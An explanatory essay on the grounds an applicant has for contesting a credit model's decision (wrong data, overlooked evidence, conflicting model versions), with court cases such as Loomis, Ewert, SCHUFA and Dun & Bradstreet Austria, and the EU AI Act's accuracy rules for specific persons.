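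Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's scores for files close to the applicant's. The formula shows whether each feature pushes the score up or down. Suppose that, for people whose number is above 0.50, the same model's score falls from nearly 1 just above 0.50 to 0 at 1. LIME would show that the model has the direction wrong for someone at 0.60. That person's score of 0.80 is also wrong, but the model correctly accepts them and everyone else between 0.50 and 0.70.

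A third method, Anchors, finds a few facts that are nearly always enough to make the model decide as it did. Alice might think other facts about her should outweigh them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if an applicant's intuition is correct and conflicts with a counterfactual or an anchor, then, under mild conditions, the model makes a wrong decision for some file near the applicant's. A correct intuition that conflicts with LIME shows only that some nearby probability is wrong. Most models have errors of both kinds, so neither conflict is a strong reason to reverse a particular decision.

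The intuition may also be wrong. A lender can have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and people with very high incomes sometimes have irregular earnings. Explanations still seem useful for finding possible errors. If Alice learns that one missed payment made the difference, and she has never missed one, she knows to dispute that record.

### Wrong information in the file

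Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake, and that model A gives Alice's corrected file a score of 0.15. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the rejection was epistemically incorrect if the model makes the correct decision for every file. That is a strong condition, but they point out that a lender could deny it only by questioning the model it relies on. A simpler argument doesn't need the condition. The lender would have lent to anyone else with Alice's real record, so by its own policy it should lend to her.

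Alice can win this argument even if the original score was calibrated. Suppose 1,000 people have a missed payment on file, but 100 of those entries are errors. Of the 100 people with errors, 15 default, as do 285 of the other 900. The overall default rate is 0.30, so a score of 0.30 is calibrated for the whole group. Once Alice proves that she is one of the 100, the lender can still defend its model, but it may owe her a new decision because only 15% of the people with errors default.

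Finding an error would not help her if correcting it lowered her score only to 0.22, because the lender would still reject her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting applicants see their data and try a limited number of alternative values in the model. They acknowledge that this could expose a company's proprietary information. It could also show dishonest applicants which facts to misstate.

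### Evidence the model left out

A file without mistakes can still lack something important. In the earlier example of job losses, 1,000 people have a score of 0.30, but those who have just lost their jobs default at a rate of 70% and the rest at 20%. If Alice proves that she still has her job, her score should fall to 0.20, just low enough for a loan. The rejection was correct given her file, but not given everything the lender now knows. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like Alice's employment overruling evidence, and appeal to Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

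They also offer a theorem that using more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, if the probabilities are right for the features used. The theorem treats rejecting a repayer and accepting a defaulter as equally bad, so it is guaranteed to hold only when the cutoff is 0.50. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.18 probability of default, which is below the lender's cutoff. The lender accepts them all, and 180 default. New evidence then separates them into 600 people with a probability of 0.10 and 400 with a probability of 0.30, which is above the cutoff. The lender now rejects the 400, of whom 280 would have repaid, and accepts 60 people who default, so the number of mistakes rises from 180 to 340.

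The new decisions are still better for the lender. A cutoff of 0.20 makes sense if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. If each accepted defaulter counts as four mistakes, the total falls from 720 to 520. So the principle holds once errors are weighted as the cutoff implies, although more people who would have repaid are now refused a loan.

Applicants will also mainly volunteer evidence that helps them. Suppose half of the 800 people who kept their jobs send proof. The lender can lower their scores to 0.20, but of the 600 people who sent nothing, 220 will default, a rate of 37%. Their score of 0.30 is now too low, and correcting it raises the scores of 400 people who kept their jobs but didn't send proof.

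Lenders rarely have outcome records for the kinds of evidence an applicant might send. If Alice sends a warm letter from her employer, someone has to decide how much it should count. The obvious guide is the default rate among people who send such letters, but nobody has measured it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which Alice has to explain why the evidence matters. Nobody will be able to correct some normatively incorrect decisions. Their example is a borrower who looks certain to default but will win the lottery and repay.

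### Models that conflict

Alice may have no new facts to offer and still be able to show that the lender's choice of model decided her case. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, varying choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other. Of the resulting versions, 35 reject Alice and 65 accept her. If her features warrant a loan, the 35 are wrong about her. If they warrant rejection, the 65 are wrong. A version picked at random is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least

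$$\min(0.35,\ 0.65)=0.35 .$$

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound for any split between versions, assuming that the data about the person are correct. The bound holds even if nobody knows which decision is right. The estimate is rough because the 100 versions are only a sample of those the lender could have trained. The 95% interval for the share that would reject Alice is 26% to 45%. The estimate also tends to be too low when the versions are almost evenly divided. If exactly half of all possible versions would reject her, the estimate would average 0.46 across samples of 100, instead of 0.50.

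The bound is weaker than it looks, because it applies before the lender has picked a version. The lender has already rejected Alice, and that rejection was wrong exactly if her features warrant a loan. If the majority of versions is right about 80% of the people with her 65–35 split, the probability that her rejection was wrong is 80%. If the majority is right about only 10% of them, the probability is 10%. A version picked at random would be wrong 41% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. The bound holds in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which one is Alice's.

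A lender may also have picked its version for a good reason, such as better results on new applicants. In that case the version isn't a random draw, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the bound doesn't apply.

The versions' scores might also differ only slightly. Suppose the 65 versions give Alice 0.19 and the 35 give her 0.21. A lender that gains $100 on a repaid loan and loses $300 on a default would expect to gain $24 from her at the lower score and $16 at the higher one, so it could reverse the rejection at little risk. If the scores were 0.05 and 0.60, the lender would have much more reason to investigate, because at least some of its versions would be badly wrong.

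Reconciling or averaging the versions could remove the conflict, but not necessarily in Alice's favour. Suppose the 65 versions that accept her give her 0.18 and the other 35 give her 0.30. The average is

$$0.65\times 0.18+0.35\times 0.30=0.222,$$

so the averaged model rejects her although most versions would have accepted her. Still, she has a good argument for asking the lender to use the average, since averaging equally accurate models that disagree improves accuracy and makes the result less arbitrary. A lender that could have had this at little cost will find it hard to justify deciding her case with a single version.

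Alice may still have other complaints against the lender even if all 100 versions reject her. The bound is then zero, but the versions may all be wrong. When the versions conflict, human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Banerjee and colleagues, who study when to send cases to an expert, assume that the expert gives the right answer. That may be reasonable for labelling a document, but a loan officer can't reliably know whether Alice will default. Human review gives her a second judgement and possibly a chance to offer evidence.

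### Which grounds survive on each view

The grounds that depend on facts about Alice are valid on every view of probability, but whether the argument from conflicting models works depends more on what a probability is.

| Ground | Frequency view | Propensity view | Epistemic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The lender used the rate for a group she isn't in | The score describes a situation that isn't hers | The score depends on false evidence |
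| Overlooked evidence | She also belongs to a narrower group with a different rate | The model ignores something that affects her chance | The lender now has evidence that the score leaves out |
| Conflicting models | Some are wrong about the rate for her file, if enough people share it | Some are wrong about whether her chance is above the cutoff | Some are wrong if the evidence supports only one answer |

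On the frequency view, overlooked evidence helps Alice only if the lender can count enough people in the narrower group. If her file is unique, there is also no useful rate to check the 100 versions against. On the propensity view, the bound applies even to Alice's own chance, because that chance is either above 0.20 or not.

Permissivists, who think the same evidence can support more than one probability, could say that 0.19 and 0.21 are both reasonable. Then none of the versions has to be mistaken, and the bound fails because there is no single correct decision. Höltgen, who denies there are true probabilities, would presumably reject the bound too. Alice could still complain that a random seed decided whether she got a loan, but she would be objecting to arbitrary treatment, not error.

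One form of the bound doesn't assume that Alice has a correct probability of repaying. If there is a fact about whether she would have repaid, then either the 35 versions that reject her or the 65 that accept her are wrong, so a version picked at random is normatively incorrect with a probability of at least 0.35. But a lender that uses a cutoff has already accepted errors of this kind, so the result gives the lender little reason to change its decision.

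### Group scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis raised a similar problem in a criminal court. After he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer, the judge referred at sentencing to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, he objected that he couldn't check the tool's secret method, that its scores described groups and not individuals, and that it took gender into account. In his brief, on file with the Wisconsin Court System, he accused the state of effectively admitting that "a defendant is being sentenced as part of a group".

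In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled without dissent that judges could keep using scores for the risk of reoffending, within limits. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may treat a score as one factor in deciding whether to divert someone bound for prison to an alternative, whether the person can be supervised safely, and on what terms. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or gets a longer sentence. The trial judge had said Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the scores.

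Loomis was right that his scores were based on other people's behaviour, but so is every statistical estimate of one person's risk of reoffending, and judges also draw on their experience with other defendants when they estimate risk. The limits on using the scores make more sense as a rule about what group evidence may be used for. A group's reoffending rate can help a court allocate supervision across many offenders without being a good reason to punish one of them more.

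In *The Specific Evidence Rule* (2022), Kyriakos Kotsoglou defends a rule that requires specific evidence, not only group statistics. Several higher courts have overturned decisions that relied only on group statistics, including one in the case of the heroin smuggler Charles Shonubi. The trial judge in that case deferred to the demand for specific evidence but complained that it had no legal basis. Kotsoglou argues that whether to make this demand is a political choice that reflects how much a legal system values personal autonomy and dignity, and that no theory of statistics can settle it.

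Kotsoglou uses an example from the philosopher L. J. Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The probability that any given spectator got in without paying is 0.501. If a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not, the organisers could win against that spectator and, by the same argument, against all the others, including the 499 who paid.

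Kotsoglou regards this as a contradiction, since the court would have found against 1,000 people while knowing that only 501 hadn't paid. A lender that rejects 1,000 people at 0.30 doesn't contradict itself, because it claims only that each loan is too risky, not that any of the applicants will default. Alice's case for specific evidence is therefore weaker than a defendant's. Nobody has accused her of anything, and a lender that had to ignore group rates would have little evidence to use. Her case is stronger when the lender could easily get evidence about her and chooses not to.

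### Whether the tool works for her group

Alice might instead argue that the lender never checked its model on people like her. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, made a similar claim against Canada's prison service, which used psychological and statistical tools to make decisions about him. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and no research confirmed that they were valid for Indigenous people. The service said in 2005 that it would do this research but never completed it.

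Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada applied this duty to the results of the service's assessment tools. Schmitz (2018) reports that the court declared, by seven votes to two, that the service was breaching the duty by using the tools without first taking such steps to ensure that they were valid and free of cultural bias for Indigenous prisoners. According to Law360 Canada's *Constitutional Issues* (2018), Ewert had also argued that the tools infringed his constitutional rights, but the declaration concerned the statutory duty.

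The court therefore treated a test result as information that can be inaccurate. It was enough for Ewert to show that the service hadn't properly checked whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous people. He didn't have to prove that they were inaccurate, or that his own risk was lower than his scores suggested. This is close to asking for multicalibration on a list of groups that includes Indigenous prisoners, and the institution, not the person it scores, has the duty to check. The ruling doesn't guarantee anyone a better score, since a proper study might find that the tools work or that they underestimate risk.

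### Credit scores and European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Alice several ways to challenge a score. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and she can see the data held about her and have errors corrected. Article 22 also prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even under these exceptions, Alice could ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

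The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that these rules can cover a credit score as well as the decision a bank bases on it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but wouldn't reveal the factors and their weights. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

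The court held that producing the score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell OQ how it reached the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have known.

The judgment also describes the assumption behind scoring, that people with comparable characteristics will behave similarly. The court did not object to this assumption. Where national law permits automated scoring, it required suitable safeguards, including appropriate statistical methods, correction of inaccuracies and measures to minimise the risk of errors. It did not require the score to match a true individual probability. The safeguards concern data and method, and an auditor can check them under any interpretation of probability.

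A German law cited in the case permits lenders to use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant and the method is scientifically recognised, and it forbids scores based exclusively on addresses. A lender that gave Alice 0.28 solely because of her postcode would break this law, even if it had counted the defaults there correctly. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the European court sent the case back for the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

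The European court relied on this judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received, including her score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information didn't match the profiling that had led to her rejection. Her complaint was partly about sincerity, since the score she was shown may not have been the one used to reject her.

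The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can check that the data are correct and contest the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. The company may have to show the secret information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes.

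These rules make it easier for Alice to find wrong data than to know when a challenge should succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues cite legal scholars who call the right to contest "barely articulated" in the GDPR, and suggest filling the gap with their own three grounds. They argue that Alice's right to give her point of view should let her submit overlooked evidence. They also argue that her right to an explanation should arguably let her try other values in the model and see how often equally good models give conflicting predictions about her.

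It seems natural to read the right to give a point of view as including the right to submit evidence. Contesting a prediction because other models conflict with it requires a broader reading of the law, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns the procedure actually applied, and the other 99 versions of the lender's model played no part in Alice's rejection. The lender's duty to minimise errors may be a better basis for that challenge. If the lender could make its scores more accurate by averaging the versions, with little extra effort, it should have to explain why it didn't.

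### Accuracy for specific persons under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates companies that provide or use AI systems. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which can include systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and must document accuracy both overall and for "specific persons". Where appropriate, they must also tell the organisations that use a system how it performs for such persons.

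Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* by having the provider train several models of similar accuracy and report the share that disagree with the majority about each person, which they call the conflict ratio. Alice's would be 0.35, the same number as in the bound of Freiesleben and colleagues. A lender could then involve a human in cases with a high ratio, although Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that this goes beyond what the Act requires of organisations that use a system.

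Frohnapfel and colleagues' legal argument depends heavily on the words "specific persons". The full phrase in the Act is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy for groups, which is much easier to define, is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the persons, and that a provider may never meet the people a lender uses the provider's system on.

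The conflict ratio measures how much the decision about a person depends on the choice of model. That is worth knowing, but it isn't quite a measure of accuracy for one person either. Suppose half of the people with Alice's file default. With a cutoff of 0.20, every good model will reject her, and the ratio will be zero although her outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. If a fifth of them default, good models may split evenly on whether to reject her, even if their scores are all between 0.19 and 0.21.

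The amount of conflict found between models also depends on how the provider trains them. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which good models should split evenly on about half the cases. Training 10,000 models on the same records greatly underestimated the conflict, while training 200 models on resampled records revealed most of it. A provider that wanted to look consistent could therefore vary the training very little. On records of reoffending, 500 models were enough to reveal conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% in a complete search of more than two million simple decision trees.

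A provider could also overstate the conflict between models by including poor ones. When Frohnapfel and colleagues tested models that predict employment, the best model was correct for 77.6% of people, and they counted any model within ten percentage points of it as comparable. A lender could reasonably object to a ratio that gives a model with 68% accuracy the same weight as one with 77%.

Official technical standards will largely determine how providers measure accuracy, but the bodies writing them are behind schedule. The Act as originally passed would apply most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 or 2027. The European Commission responded to the delay by proposing amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which were still going through the legislative process when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote their paper.
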